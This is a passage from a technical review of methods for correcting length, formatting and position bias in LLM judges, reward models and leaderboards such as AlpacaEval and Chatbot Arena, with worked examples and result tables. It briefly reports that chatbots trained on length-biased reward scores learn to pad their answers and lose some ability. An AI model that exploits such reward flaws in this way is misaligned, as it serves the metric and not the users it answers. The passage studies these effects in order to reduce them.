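AlpacaEval's own correction shows the same pattern. When Huang and colleagues reproduced it, the correction raised GPT-4 Turbo's correlation with the February 2024 ranking from 0.927 to 0.975, close to the published figures. It raised the correlation with the August ranking, which covered more chatbots, only from 0.944 to 0.953. The increase to 0.98 that made length control well known therefore depended a good deal on when the comparison was made.

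The method also works on formatting. When Huang and colleagues replaced length with a count of headers, lists and bold text, the average gain on RewardBench was 1.86 points. Correcting for length and formatting together gained 2.58 points, less than the 2.93 from length alone. They suggest this is because the two features overlap, since long answers usually have more headings, and because their way of combining the two treats them as equally important.

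### Training a chatbot on corrected rewards

Huang and colleagues also used the corrected scores for training. For each of about 60,000 instructions, they generated five answers with the chatbot to be trained, scored them with a reward model, and kept the best and worst. They then trained the chatbot on these pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the other. They did this for two chatbots and two reward models.

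The table shows length-controlled AlpacaEval win rates in percent:

| Chatbot and reward model | Before training | Original scores | Fixed penalty | Regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, FsfairX | 23.9 | 41.8 | 50.0 | 51.4 |
| Llama 3 8B, GRM | 23.9 | 41.0 | 48.4 | 50.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B, FsfairX | 47.0 | 62.8 | 67.5 | 69.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B, GRM | 47.0 | 63.2 | 66.3 | 70.5 |

Regression added 7 to 10 points over the original scores, though the fixed penalty also gave most of that gain. Training on the original scores made Llama's answers about 23% longer, while training with regression made them about 5% shorter. Gemma's answers still grew with regression, from 1,521 characters to about 1,790, but with the original scores they grew to between 2,106 and 2,365.

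The win rates come from an LLM judge with its own length correction, and no people compared the trained chatbots. Eight standard benchmarks in knowledge, math and reasoning give a more independent check. Training lowered the average benchmark score in every case, but regression reduced the loss by 0.9 to 3.0 points. The chatbots trained on uncorrected scores apparently lost some ability because those scores rewarded length.

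### Style control on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena applies the same idea to human votes. Its ordinary ranking, a Bradley–Terry model, gives each chatbot a strength β and uses the same formula as a reward model for the chance that A beats B, logistic(β_A − β_B). In August 2024 LMSYS, the research group that then ran the site, added style to the formula. As LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) explains, the prediction becomes

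P(A beats B) = logistic(β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)

The four z terms compare the two answers on length in tokens, markdown lists, headers and bold text. LMSYS computes each term by normalizing the relative difference, (A − B) / (A + B). Before normalization, answers of 500 and 520 tokens differ by only 0.02, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 0.33. The ranking uses only the β values.

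LMSYS fitted the formula with different sets of features and got these coefficients:

| Features in the model | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length and markdown | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Markdown only | not included | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | not included | not included | not included |

A one-unit increase in the normalized length feature raises a chatbot's chance of beating an equally strong one from 50% to 56%. A one-unit increase in the list feature raises it to just under 51%. When length is left out of the regression, the list coefficient is more than three times as large, because answers with lists tend to be long and the coefficient also reflects the effect of length. Correcting for only one of the two features will therefore give a misleading estimate of how much it matters.

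The correction moved GPT-4o mini from 6th to 11th place and Grok-2 mini from 6th to 18th. Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. LMSYS published both rankings, which seems right, since people who vote for a well-formatted answer aren't making a mistake in the way that an LLM judge is when it rewards padding. Which ranking to use depends on what the reader wants to know about a chatbot.

Style control is still in use. Arena publishes its text, vision, search and document rankings with and without it. The company has also extended the method:

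- Arena tested a version with emoji and tone. Grok-3 and an experimental Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking, while the more neutral Claude 3.7 rose.
- In August 2025, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), the search leaderboard went back to the ordinary formula by default, because style affected votes differently there than in chat.
- In May 2026 Arena added two terms for votes collected during ordinary chats. One corrects for a preference for the left-hand answer, and the other for an advantage to models from the same company as the earlier turns.

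A developer can run the same regression on an LLM judge's verdicts. Arena-Hard-v2, a benchmark with an LLM judge, includes a length term in its Bradley–Terry model, and *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026) used it to check that a new training method still beat two competing ones after accounting for length. Arena, then called LMArena, made the code for its version public by releasing its ranking software with a style-control example, and LMArena (2025) released 140,000 conversations with votes and the length and markdown counts for each.

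### When longer answers are better

All of these corrections assume that, apart from what the other terms explain, longer answers are no better than shorter ones. In the invented example, suppose the questions ask how to upgrade a program, and the 400-word answers tell the reader to back up their files while most of the 100-word ones don't. The reward model gives no points for length itself, but it gives long answers 2.5 points more on average because they include the backup. The expected scores are still 2.0 and 4.5, so the correction still subtracts 2.5 points more from the long answer, and the short one wins even if following it makes the reader lose their files. A reward model that gives 2.5 points for padding would produce the same scores for the same lengths, so no regression on them can distinguish the two models.

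Adding terms for the chatbot and the instruction only partly separates the effect of length from that of quality. If one chatbot is both wordier and more capable, the chatbot term can account for its extra ability. But a chatbot may also write more on the questions where it has more to offer, and the regression then attributes the value of that extra content to length.

*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) tested six LLM judges with an explicit list of grading criteria. Within a single question, longer answers scored higher, with median rank correlations between 0.60 and 0.74, a pattern that resembles severe length bias. The paper attributes it to longer answers meeting more of the criteria, in which case a regression within questions would have removed credit they had earned. Answers from GPT-5.6 Luna, at about 230 characters, averaged 0.875, while answers from Claude Sonnet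 5, more than twice as long, averaged 0.868. This comparison fits the paper's explanation better than a simple preference for length, but it isn't conclusive, since a length bonus could be hiding a difference in quality.

Other features have the same problem. In Arena's tone data, very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time. Arena says this is likely because some users had asked the chatbot to roast them. If so, correcting for tone would penalize chatbots for following instructions.

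Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a leaderboard that corrects human votes for length, markdown and loading time. Users preferred slower answers, and Scale AI suggests that they associate a wait with more careful work. Correcting for loading time alone dropped Claude Opus 4.1 with extended thinking from 2nd place to 7th. But Scale AI found that thinking produced better results on difficult prompts, so on those prompts thinking causes both the wait and the higher quality.

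LMSYS and Scale AI both acknowledge that their data can't rule out such hidden causes. LMSYS notes, for example, that a worked explanation makes an answer to a reasoning question both longer and better. It proposes randomized trials to separate the effects.

Even an experiment may not fully separate length from quality. *JudgmentBench* (2026) had human raters compare outputs of deliberately different quality, but the better output was also longer in 99.3% of the comparisons, so a regression could hardly separate the two effects. When the researchers regenerated the outputs with the lengths reversed, the better output's win rate fell from 70.3% to 43.7%. The average of the two rates is 57%, so about two thirds of the better output's original lead over 50% was associated with length. The researchers warn that this share isn't all bias, because a longer output may contain more useful analysis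 and rewriting to a word count can change the quality.

Another option is to change the answers before judging them. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* suggests prompting a chatbot for shorter or longer answers when it doesn't produce enough of both. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* puts a length limit in the instruction, so the judge doesn't have to infer how long a good answer should be. This works better for benchmarks than for judging ordinary conversations, where few users state a word limit.

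Huang and colleagues address this problem with a constant that controls how much of the estimated bonus to subtract. At 0.5, the long answer in the example keeps a lead of 0.05 points. They recommend adjusting the constant when the developer already knows something about how length and quality are related, but developers usually don't and would need human judgments to find out. One way is to fit the same regression to human votes and to the judge's verdicts on the same pairs, then remove only the amount by which the judge's length coefficient exceeds the human one. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge*, which uses length control as a baseline, makes fuller use of human labels.

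## Calibrating a judge against human labels, group by group

Length control removes a judge's entire preference for length, including any part that people share. With human labels, a developer can instead check how often people agree with the judge when it favors the longer answer and when it favors the shorter one, and correct the two cases separately. Multicalibration does this for many groups of comparisons at once. In tests, it reduced length error much more than swapping or length control did. However, "error" here means disagreement with people, who may themselves prefer longer answers.

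### Calibrated overall, biased in both groups

Suppose a judge gives the first answer a probability of 0.80 in each of 200 comparisons, and people then vote on the same pairs:

| Comparisons | Number | Judge's confidence in the first answer | Share of people who prefer it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer is longer | 100 | 0.80 | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| First answer is shorter | 100 | 0.80 | 0.95 | +0.15 |
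| All | 200 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |

The judge is calibrated overall but biased in both groups. Ordinary calibration can't fix these biases. Platt scaling, for example, fits a single curve from stated confidence to corrected confidence, so it gives all 200 comparisons the same new value.

Changing the confidence to 0.65 in one group and 0.95 in the other removes the bias, but it doesn't change any verdicts, because both values are still above 0.5. It would therefore change a leaderboard that averages probabilities, as AlpacaEval does, but not one that counts wins. A correction reverses a verdict only if it moves the confidence across 0.5, as when a judge prefers longer answers with 0.55 confidence but people prefer them only 40% of the time.

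The idea comes from fairness research. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017) proposed multicalibration to protect against discrimination in predictions about people, such as whether someone will repay a loan. A bank's predictions can be right on average and still be too pessimistic about one group of applicants. The paper proves that any collection of large groups has a multicalibrated predictor that is only slightly more complex than the descriptions of the groups.

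*A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* applies this to LLM judges. Let Y be 1 if a person prefers the first answer and 0 otherwise, and let f be the judge's confidence in the first answer. The bias in a group is

bias = the largest value, over all confidence bands, of |average of (Y − f) in that group and band|

A confidence band is a range such as 0.7 to 0.8. Without bands, errors in opposite directions could cancel. A judge that gives 0.9 when the human rate is 0.7, and 0.1 when it is 0.3, has an average error of zero but is overconfident both times.

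A judge is multicalibrated if its error is small in every combination of group and band. Formally, the average error in each combination, multiplied by that combination's share of all comparisons, must be at most α × τ. The tolerance is α, and τ is an allowance for random variation that is larger for bigger groups and for less certain verdicts.

The groups must depend on the answers ("the first answer is longer"), not on the verdict ("the judge favors the longer answer"). Otherwise, a correction that reversed a verdict would also move the comparison to a different group.

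### How CaLLM works

CaLLM, the method in the paper, has five steps:

1. Ask the judge once per comparison how confident it is that the first answer is better. The judge states a number, so the developer doesn't need access to its internal probabilities.
2. Use a language model to turn each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text. Subtract one embedding from the other, which cancels much of what the answers have in common, and compress the difference to between 4 and 32 numbers.
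3. Collect human labels for a sample of comparisons and fit a correction to them, using the compressed difference and the stated confidence as inputs. The default algorithm, from *MCGrad* (2025), builds decision trees in sequence, each one fitted to the errors that remain.
4. Optionally, add named groups as further inputs: which answer is longer, how the answers were ordered, and which of them come from the judge's own model family.
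5. Apply the correction to new comparisons, which need no labels. A corrected confidence of 0.5 or more is a verdict for the first answer.

The trees can find groups that nobody has named. For instance, they might find that the judge is overconfident when its confidence is above 0.7 and one of the compressed numbers, which may be related to length, is high. In a separate check, trees of this kind were 89% to 95% accurate at predicting from the inputs which answer was longer.

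The paper proves a limit on how much bias can remain in a group that the developer hasn't named. Three things contribute to it:

- the calibration error that remains in groups the trees can represent
- missing information, measured as the part of the judge's error that the inputs don't capture multiplied by the part of group membership that they don't capture
- imperfect fitting, measured as how badly the trees approximate the group multiplied by the systematic error they could still detect

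Because the terms are multiplied, missing information does little harm if the inputs capture either the judge's errors or the group. For example, the trees don't need an input showing which answer is longer if their other inputs predict the judge's mistakes.

A correction can miss length bias if its inputs carry no information about length. Suppose a judge gives the first answer a 0.5 probability of being preferred in every pair, while people prefer it 60% of the time when it is longer and 40% when it is shorter. If the two cases are equally common, the judge is perfectly calibrated overall. If the embeddings also don't encode length, no correction based on them can detect the bias. Specifying the length groups in the calibration solves this, because the only error left is the calibration error within those groups.

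The paper also gives a condition under which the correction makes the judge more accurate, so that more of its verdicts match the human labels. Accuracy changes only when the correction reverses a verdict. Suppose it reverses 10% of verdicts, with an average confidence of 0.60 in the new ones. If that confidence is accurate, 60% of the new verdicts are right, compared with 40% of the old ones, and accuracy rises by 0.10 × 0.20, or 2 percentage points. With imperfect calibration, accuracy still rises if this expected gain is larger than an allowance for the remaining calibration error. The result assumes that the correction is well calibrated on new comparisons, which may not be true when there are few labels.

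### Comparison with other corrections

The main tests used Muse-Glimmer-30B, an open-weight model from Meta, both as the judge and to produce the embeddings. They covered five datasets, with ties removed. PKU has 73,900 pairs of answers to safety-related prompts. ArenaExpl (53,800 pairs) and PPE (10,200 pairs) contain votes from chatbot users. RewardBench has about 3,000 pairs, and MT-Bench has 709. The researchers fitted and tested the correction on each dataset using five-fold cross-validation, keeping all pairs with the same prompt in the same fold.

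To measure error, they sorted the comparisons in each group by the judge's confidence, kept a running total of Y − f, and recorded its range. For each bias, they reported the worst group's error as a percentage.

The table shows the median reduction in error across the datasets, in percent. The figures for individual methods are derived from the paper's results for each dataset. PORTIA interleaves pieces of the two answers in one prompt so that neither comes first.

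| Method | Position | Length | Family |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaLLM, no named groups | 64 | 60 | 46 |
| Swapping and averaging | 36 | 17 | 27 |
| CalibraEval | 31 | 15 | 12 |
| PORTIA | 17 | 22 | 31 |
| Length control | 8 | 10 | 14 |
| Platt scaling | 57 | 21 | 37 |

Swapping, CalibraEval, PORTIA and length control don't fit their corrections to human labels, so CaLLM has a large advantage over them on a test of agreement with those labels. Platt scaling is a fairer comparison because it uses the same labels as CaLLM. It came close to CaLLM on position but removed only about a third as much length error. The group-by-group correction therefore matters most for length.

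Platt scaling probably did well on position because much of the measured position error was general overconfidence. On ArenaExpl, the uncorrected judge had an error of 16.11% for position, for family, and for a set of 1,000 groups unrelated to either. This match suggests that all three figures measure the same error across the whole dataset. The judge was certainly overconfident there. Its verdicts were right 63% of the time, but its log loss, which heavily penalizes confident mistakes, was 0.76, worse than the 0.69 it would have scored by answering 50% for every pair.

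Length error varied more between datasets:

| Dataset | Uncorrected | Length control | Platt scaling | CaLLM | CaLLM with named groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU | 22.5 | 21.2 | 18.6 | 5.6 | 2.8 |
| ArenaExpl | 16.2 | 13.2 | 9.5 | 4.5 | 2.6 |
| PPE | 16.1 | 14.5 | 11.7 | 7.5 | 4.0 |
| RewardBench | 13.1 | 7.6 | 10.3 | 5.2 | 4.7 |
| MT-Bench | 16.2 | 14.6 | 18.5 | 13.5 | 12.3 |

Naming the groups reduced length error by a further 32% on average, and by more than 40% on each of the three largest datasets. This takes little work, since a program can count the words in each answer. Length control's weak results are not surprising, because it is designed to remove the judge's length preference, while the test compares the judge with people.

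Without named groups, CaLLM had the lowest error of the five bias corrections in 11 of 14 cases. The three exceptions were on the two smallest datasets, RewardBench and MT-Bench. On RewardBench, swapping and PORTIA did better on position bias (6.1% and 6.2%, against 6.9% for CaLLM), and length control and PORTIA did better on family bias. On MT-Bench, swapping did better on family bias. None of these methods beat CaLLM by more than 1.4 points.

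CaLLM raised accuracy by about 4.6 points on average over the uncorrected judge. The largest gains were on RewardBench, from 86% to 93%, and PKU, from 63% to 69%. On MT-Bench, it matched CalibraEval at 81%.

Some of these gains may have little to do with removing bias. The trees take a representation of both answers as input and are trained on human labels, so they work partly as a second, small preference model that can correct any kind of mistake. They can also learn patterns specific to a benchmark. The correct answer in RewardBench is more often the shorter one, and a correction fitted to four fifths of the dataset could use that pattern on the remaining fifth. The paper doesn't test a correction fitted to one dataset on another.

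### Human labels that favor length

CaLLM fits a judge to human labels, so the judge keeps any preference for length in those labels. Several studies find such a preference, though its size varies. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) describes a consistent but modest length bias in human preference data. The lawyers in *JudgmentBench* seem to have had a stronger bias, since they chose the better document less than half the time when the worse one was longer. They typically spent less than two minutes on a comparison, and the paper suggests that some of them may have used length as a shortcut.

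In the original comparisons, the size of the length difference mattered little to the lawyers. They chose the better document, which was nearly always the longer one, 64% of the time when the lengths were closest and 66% when they were furthest apart. CaLLM's named groups record only which answer is longer. But a judge might react to the size of the difference even if people don't, so a developer could add a group for pairs in which one answer is, for example, more than twice as long as the other.

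Calibrating to human labels can even increase a judge's preference for length. Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, modeled an LLM judge's score as

judge's score = β × human preference score + γ × features of the answer

A positive γ means that the judge rewards a feature more than people do, and a negative γ means that it rewards the feature less. All six judges tested, including GPT-4.1 and Llama-3.1-8B, rewarded length less than people did. The fitted γ for length ranged from −0.39 to −0.83 on BigGen Bench, a set of answers with human ratings, and from −0.54 to −2.05 on Chatbot Arena.

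This is compatible with audits in which judges favor padded answers, because a judge can give padding more credit than it deserves and still give it less than people do. The negative coefficients might also have nothing to do with padding. If long answers contain useful details that people notice and judges miss, people will appear to value length more in the regression. The data are observational, so they can't separate these explanations.

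Maia Polo and colleagues argue that if the aim is to agree with people, corrections should be relative to human preference, because removing a preference that judges and people share can reduce their agreement. Huang and colleagues' results fit this, since regressing out length barely improved agreement with the original human votes. CaLLM's length error has no sign, so we can't tell which way the correction went, and the judge may have ended up favoring long answers more than before.

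The choice of labels therefore determines what the correction does. PKU's annotators marked both the safer and the more helpful answer in each pair, and the CaLLM tests used the helpfulness labels. A developer who cares about safety would need the safety labels. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) found that the preferred answers to clinical questions were longer than the rejected ones even when they were no safer. RewardBench's labels come from manual checks of correctness, which should leave less room for personal taste. *Opening LLM Judges* (2026) treats agreement with preference labels as a noisy target and reports how often annotators agree with one another where that information exists.

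### How many labels it takes

CaLLM had about 59,000 labeled pairs for each fit on PKU and about 570 on MT-Bench, where it barely helped. It's unclear how many labels are enough, because the datasets also differ in other ways and the paper doesn't test smaller samples of the same dataset.

Rare groups need the most data. If a group makes up 5% of 700 labeled pairs, it has 35 pairs, and a human preference rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 17 points. A measured bias of 15 points could easily be due to chance, and splitting the group into confidence bands widens the margin further. The theoretical bound on the remaining bias is also looser for rare groups, because it divides the error by the group's share of comparisons.

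With only a few labels, a simpler correction is safer. Maia Polo and colleagues fitted their model to between 20 and 320 labels without the length and style terms, which they note are hard to use with so little data. The fitted model was consistently more accurate and better calibrated than the raw judges. A small set of labels can therefore fix general overconfidence, but it may not be enough to correct for length.

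### New judges and new chatbots

A developer who switches judges has to fit the correction again, but can keep the human labels. With Qwen 2.5-7B as the judge, the refitted correction reduced length error from 41.0% to 4.6% on ArenaExpl and had the lowest error in 10 of 12 cases. On MT-Bench, length error was still 14.2% after the correction. These results are described as transfer in the paper, but the trees fitted for one judge were not applied to the other.

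The embeddings can come from a model other than the judge. When the researchers used a much smaller model, Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, length error was higher on all five datasets, for example 7.4% instead of 5.6% on PKU. Naming the groups reduced the PKU error to 2.4%. Developers who use a closed judge should therefore name the length groups rather than rely on the embeddings to identify them.

Calibrating a judge for new chatbots is harder because they may write in styles that the labels don't cover. The cross-validation kept prompts separate but not chatbots, so the trees had usually been trained on other answers from the chatbots they were tested on.

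Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, propose a check for this. They correct judge scores using a curve fitted to trusted labels, with answer length as an optional second input. They then label a small sample of each new chatbot's answers and test whether the corrected scores differ from the labels on average. In an experiment with five systems, the correction held for three that resembled the original, including one that used a stronger model. It failed for a system designed to be unhelpful, where the corrected scores were too high by 0.31 on average. (For scale, the paper's example of a system's score is 0.72.) When a system fails the test, the developer can refit the correction with labels for that system or decline to report a score.

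The labels in this experiment came from GPT-5, not from people. With labels for about 250 of the 4,961 prompts (5%), the method ordered pairs of systems as GPT-5 did 99% of the time. GPT-5 may itself be biased by length and style, so the result doesn't show that 250 human labels would remove a length bias.

### Style

CaLLM does not directly test style. Its embeddings may well reflect markdown or tone, and the trees could then correct for them, but none of the reported groups isolates either. A developer could define style groups, such as "only the first answer has headings", in the same way as the length groups.

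Some evidence suggests that calibrating by group would be useful. On Chatbot Arena, all six judges that Maia Polo and colleagues studied gave bold text more credit than people did, with coefficients from 0.25 to 0.77. Calibrating those judges to the human votes would reduce their preference for bold text and increase their preference for length. On technical questions alone, none of the differences between judges and people was statistically significant, though the smaller sample may be the reason.

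## Training a judge on pairs where the worse answer looks better

Calibration against human labels adjusts a judge's output without changing the judge. A developer who can retrain the judge can also add training pairs in which the worse answer is longer, better formatted or more confident. In tests, this contrastive training has cut the rate at which superficial features overturn correct verdicts by at least half. Results on length and formatting alone are weaker, and the training can teach a judge to penalize features that people like.

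The method addresses a flaw in ordinary preference data. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) examined 2,500 pairs from a dataset used to train many open reward models. When only one of the two answers used lists, annotators had chosen that answer 65.5% of the time. A reward model can get many of these pairs right by favoring lists. Adding training pairs in which the worse answer has the list makes that shortcut less reliable.

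### Building the worse answers

The approach that takes the least work reuses existing answers, so it needs no new labels. Zhou and colleagues (2024) take an instruction and search the same dataset for the most similar other instruction, capping the similarity so that the two requests really differ. They then use the other instruction's answer as the worse answer to the first. For example, if the first instruction asks for three rivers in France, the worse answer might be a fluent paragraph about the longest rivers in Europe.

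The search does not ensure that the borrowed answer looks better than the correct one. Zhou and colleagues tried to select for this by training a classifier to recognize attractive answers without seeing the instruction, then borrowing the answers it rated highest. The resulting judge averaged 47.1% accuracy on LLMBar, compared with 54.8% without the classifier. They had more success adding extra worse answers chosen for their similarity to the correct answer, which raised the average to 57.2%.

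Park, Jwa and colleagues (2024), in *OffsetBias*, use strong models to write the worse answers, in two ways:

- For an off-topic answer, GPT-4 writes a variant of the instruction and answers that instead. The correct answer comes from a weaker model or from the original dataset, so it is often less detailed.
- For an erroneous answer, GPT-4 or Claude 3 Opus writes something that looks right but has a deliberate flaw, such as a wrong fact or a missing part. The example in one prompt is a polished description of the kookaburra that calls it native to Korea.

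They had first prompted GPT-4 to write wrong answers with a particular bias, but it had trouble making them difficult enough. They also discarded any pair that both GPT-3.5 and a judge trained on ordinary data got right. This filter and checks for failed generations removed about 60% of the pairs, leaving 8,504.

Zhou and colleagues (2026) specify which feature the worse answer should emphasize, such as length or formatting. Given an instruction and the feature, GPT-4o writes a plausible answer that emphasizes the feature but contains a subtle error. GPT-4o then checks whether the original chosen answer is still better. This check removed 11.9% of the generated answers.

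Two PhD students reviewed 100 of the remaining examples. The chosen answer was still better in 96 of them, but the new answer had the intended feature in only 87. All 14 formatting examples had it, compared with 12 of the 15 length examples, so some of the training pairs meant to counter length bias don't do so.

### The loss for reward models

A reward model usually learns from one chosen and one rejected answer at a time. Zhou and colleagues compare the chosen answer with several wrong ones at once, using the InfoNCE loss:

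loss = −ln [ e^(s⁺/τ) / (e^(s⁺/τ) + e^(s⁻/τ) + Σ e^(s̃ᵢ/τ)) ]

Here s⁺ is the score of the chosen answer, s⁻ is that of the original rejected answer, and the s̃ᵢ are those of the added flawed answers. The temperature τ, set to 0.5, controls how strongly the loss concentrates on the highest-scoring answers.

In this made-up example, the reward model slightly prefers a padded wrong answer to the correct one:

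| Answer | Score | e^(score/0.5) | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | 2.0 | 54.6 | 33% |
| Original rejected | 1.0 | 7.4 | 5% |
| Flawed and padded | 2.2 | 81.5 | 50% |
| Flawed, with heavy markdown | 1.5 | 20.1 | 12% |

The loss is −ln(0.334), or 1.10. Training pushes each wrong answer's score down in proportion to its share, so it pushes the padded answer's score down 11 times as hard as the original rejected answer's. If the padded answer's score falls to 1.2 and the others stay the same, the chosen answer's share rises to 59% and the loss falls to 0.53.

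Without the two added answers, the chosen answer would have 88% of the total and the loss would be only 0.13. Training would then barely change the model, even though it scores padding above a correct answer.

### The reward for judges that write out their reasoning

A judge that writes an analysis before its verdict needs a different procedure. Zhou and colleagues first fine-tune it on analyses written by GPT-4o, with 100 examples for each bias. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the judge evaluates the same pair several times and each attempt earns

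reward = 1 if the verdict matches the label, otherwise 0, minus 0.5 if the format is wrong

Training makes an attempt more likely if its reward is above the average for its group. Suppose the judge picks the padded answer in three of four attempts and the correct answer in the other. The correct attempt gets a reward of 1 when the group's average is 0.25, so training reinforces the reasoning that led to it. If all four attempts are correct and properly formatted, none is above average and training reinforces none of them. The most useful pairs are therefore those the judge sometimes gets wrong.

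Neither the loss nor the reward contains a term for length or formatting, so any change in the judge's preference for them has to come from the choice of training pairs.

### Results on LLMBar and MT-Bench

The two projects from 2024 both report accuracy on LLMBar. Zhou and colleagues trained a judge based on Vicuna-7B, and Park and colleagues trained one based on Llama 3 8B. In this table of accuracy in percent, the average covers all five sets equally:

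| Judge | Natural | Neighbor | Manual | GPTOut | GPTInst | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B, ordinary training | 71.5 | 25.0 | 29.4 | 48.9 | 23.9 | 39.7 |
| Vicuna-7B, borrowed answers added | 69.0 | 65.7 | 39.1 | 39.4 | 72.8 | 57.2 |
| Llama 3 8B, ordinary training | 81.5 | 64.2 | 57.6 | 59.6 | 73.4 | 67.3 |
| Llama 3 8B, OffsetBias added | 86.5 | 81.0 | 71.7 | 60.6 | 91.8 | 78.3 |

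Most of Vicuna's gain is on Neighbor and GPTInst. The wrong answers in both sets respond to a similar but different instruction, like the borrowed answers in Vicuna's training data. The judge has learned to detect when an answer belongs to another question, which is useful, but it may be no better at ignoring polished writing.

On GPTOut, where GPT-4 wrote an attractive but unhelpful answer to the actual instruction, Vicuna's accuracy fell from 48.9% to 39.4%. The set has only 47 pairs, so the drop could be chance. Zhou and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's answers have a distinctive style that borrowed answers lack. But GPT-4 wrote most of the worse answers in OffsetBias, and training on those raised GPTOut accuracy by only one point, so unfamiliarity with GPT-4's style is probably not the whole problem.

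OffsetBias also raised agreement with people on MT-Bench, where the judge matched the human label in 77.9% of comparisons, up from 73.7% with ordinary training. When the two answers were swapped, the judge gave the same verdict in 88.4% of pairs, up from 78.6%. Some of the gain in agreement may therefore come from lower position bias or better error detection.

The erroneous answers seem to matter more than the off-topic ones for everyday comparisons. Park and colleagues retrained the judge, leaving out one kind at a time, and measured its accuracy on MT-Bench, this time using GPT-4's labels as well as human ones. Accuracy fell from 80.5% to 77.1% without the erroneous answers but only to 80.1% without the off-topic ones. On LLMBar the off-topic answers mattered more, as expected given the overlap in how they were constructed. A judge trained only on borrowed or off-topic answers could therefore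 get an excellent LLMBar score but improve little elsewhere.

### Results on bias sensitivity

Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested their training on JudgeBiasBench, where the bias sensitivity rate is the share of correct verdicts that become wrong once a feature favors the worse answer. They also used four general benchmarks, including JudgeBench, a set of difficult questions whose answers are objectively right or wrong. The results for Qwen2.5-7B were:

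| Type of judge | Training | Bias sensitivity rate | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning judge | Ordinary pairs | 20.7% | 53.4% |
| Reasoning judge | Flawed answers added | 10.8% | 49.7% |
| Reward model | Ordinary pairs | 33.3% | 60.9% |
| Reward model | Flawed answers added, InfoNCE loss | 12.2% | 58.3% |
| Reward model | Flawed answers added, hinge loss | 14.4% | 63.1% |

The rate fell by about half for the reasoning judge and by nearly two thirds for the reward model. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the training largely preserves general ability. That is roughly right, since scores on some other benchmarks improved, but scores on JudgeBench fell by 3.7 and 2.6 points. JudgeBench has only a few hundred pairs, so either drop could be due to chance. But it tests whether a judge can recognize a correct answer to a hard question, so a developer who needs that ability should check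 it after training.

The hinge loss in the last row may avoid the drop in accuracy. It stops penalizing the judge once the chosen answer leads each rejected one by a fixed margin. With the same added answers, it achieved most of the reduction in bias and the highest JudgeBench score in the table. Most of the benefit therefore comes from the data, so a developer could start with the simpler loss.

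Zhou and colleagues also trained models of different sizes. After training, larger reasoning judges were less sensitive to bias than smaller ones, while reward models had similarly low sensitivity at every size. Accuracy on the general benchmarks rose with size for both.

The bias sensitivity rates in the table are averages over 12 biases for the reasoning judge and 9 for the reward model. These biases include race and gender, so you can't tell from the averages alone how much the effect of length or formatting fell.

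### Length and formatting on their own

OffsetBias includes a small test of length bias, with 17 hand-checked pairs in which the longer answer is wrong. Llama 3 8B was right in 23.5% of these comparisons before any training as a judge, 76.5% after training on ordinary preference data, and 85.3% with OffsetBias added. Most of the improvement came from the ordinary data. Each pair was judged in both orders, and adding OffsetBias produced three more correct verdicts out of 34.

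The effect on a reward model was larger. Park and colleagues retrained FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM with OffsetBias, then averaged the new weights with the original ones to preserve the model's existing abilities. It judged 14 of 17 pairs correctly, up from seven. The test is tiny, but Huang and colleagues' regression study provides some independent support, since the OffsetBias reward model had almost no length preference even before their correction.

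Bharadwaj and colleagues provide the best evidence on whether contrastive training brings a judge's preferences closer to people's on each feature. They took pairs in which neither answer had a given feature and had GPT-4o rewrite the rejected answer to add it. They then fine-tuned reward models on these pairs and ordinary pairs from Chatbot Arena.

The test used 100 pairs per feature, each containing two versions of the same answer. Three people judged each pair, and the miscalibration rate is the share of pairs in which the reward model's choice differed from the majority's.

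This rate fell by only 3.4 points for length and rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for list formatting. It fell much more for jargon (17.1 points) and vagueness (22.8 points). With 100 pairs per feature, the changes for length and formatting could be due to chance, but they give little evidence that the training helped much with either.

Results on formatting probably got worse because, before the extra training, the reward models already chose the list version about as often as people did. Training them to reject answers with lists then pushed them below the human rate. Their average RewardBench score barely changed, so a developer who checked only that benchmark would have missed the overcorrection.

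How much people like lists may depend on the question and the reader, so a developer should compare the judge's preference for lists with that of the intended readers before building training pairs. If the two already match, contrastive training on lists can only increase disagreement between them.

### Learning the opposite bias

All of these methods add pairs in which the worse answer tends to have the attractive feature. A judge can fit such pairs by learning that long or well-formatted answers are bad, which is as superficial as the original preference. Park and colleagues acknowledge that their data has a bias in the opposite direction and advise against using it alone. They combined it with 268,000 ordinary pairs for training, so it made up about 3% of the total.

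A judge that penalizes length does well on JudgeBiasBench, so the benchmark would not reveal this problem. To detect it, a developer needs pairs in which the longer answer is better, like Soumik's truncation pairs, and pairs in which padding makes no difference.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Making Bias Non-Predictive*, propose a way to prevent it. They argue that a model will exploit any cue that predicts its reward, so the cue should point to the right answer exactly half the time. Each of their training questions has two options and an added claim that favors one of them, such as that 90% of people choose it. The model earns a reward for a correct answer and a bonus for resisting a claim that favors the wrong option. It loses points for following such a claim, and it earns no bonus for agreeing with a claim that favors the right option.

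This training raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy on false claims from 70.1% to 83.3%, and the model still did well on true claims. It also became more resistant to cues it had not seen in training. The share of its answers that stayed the same after irrelevant information was added to the question rose by 39.1 percentage points.

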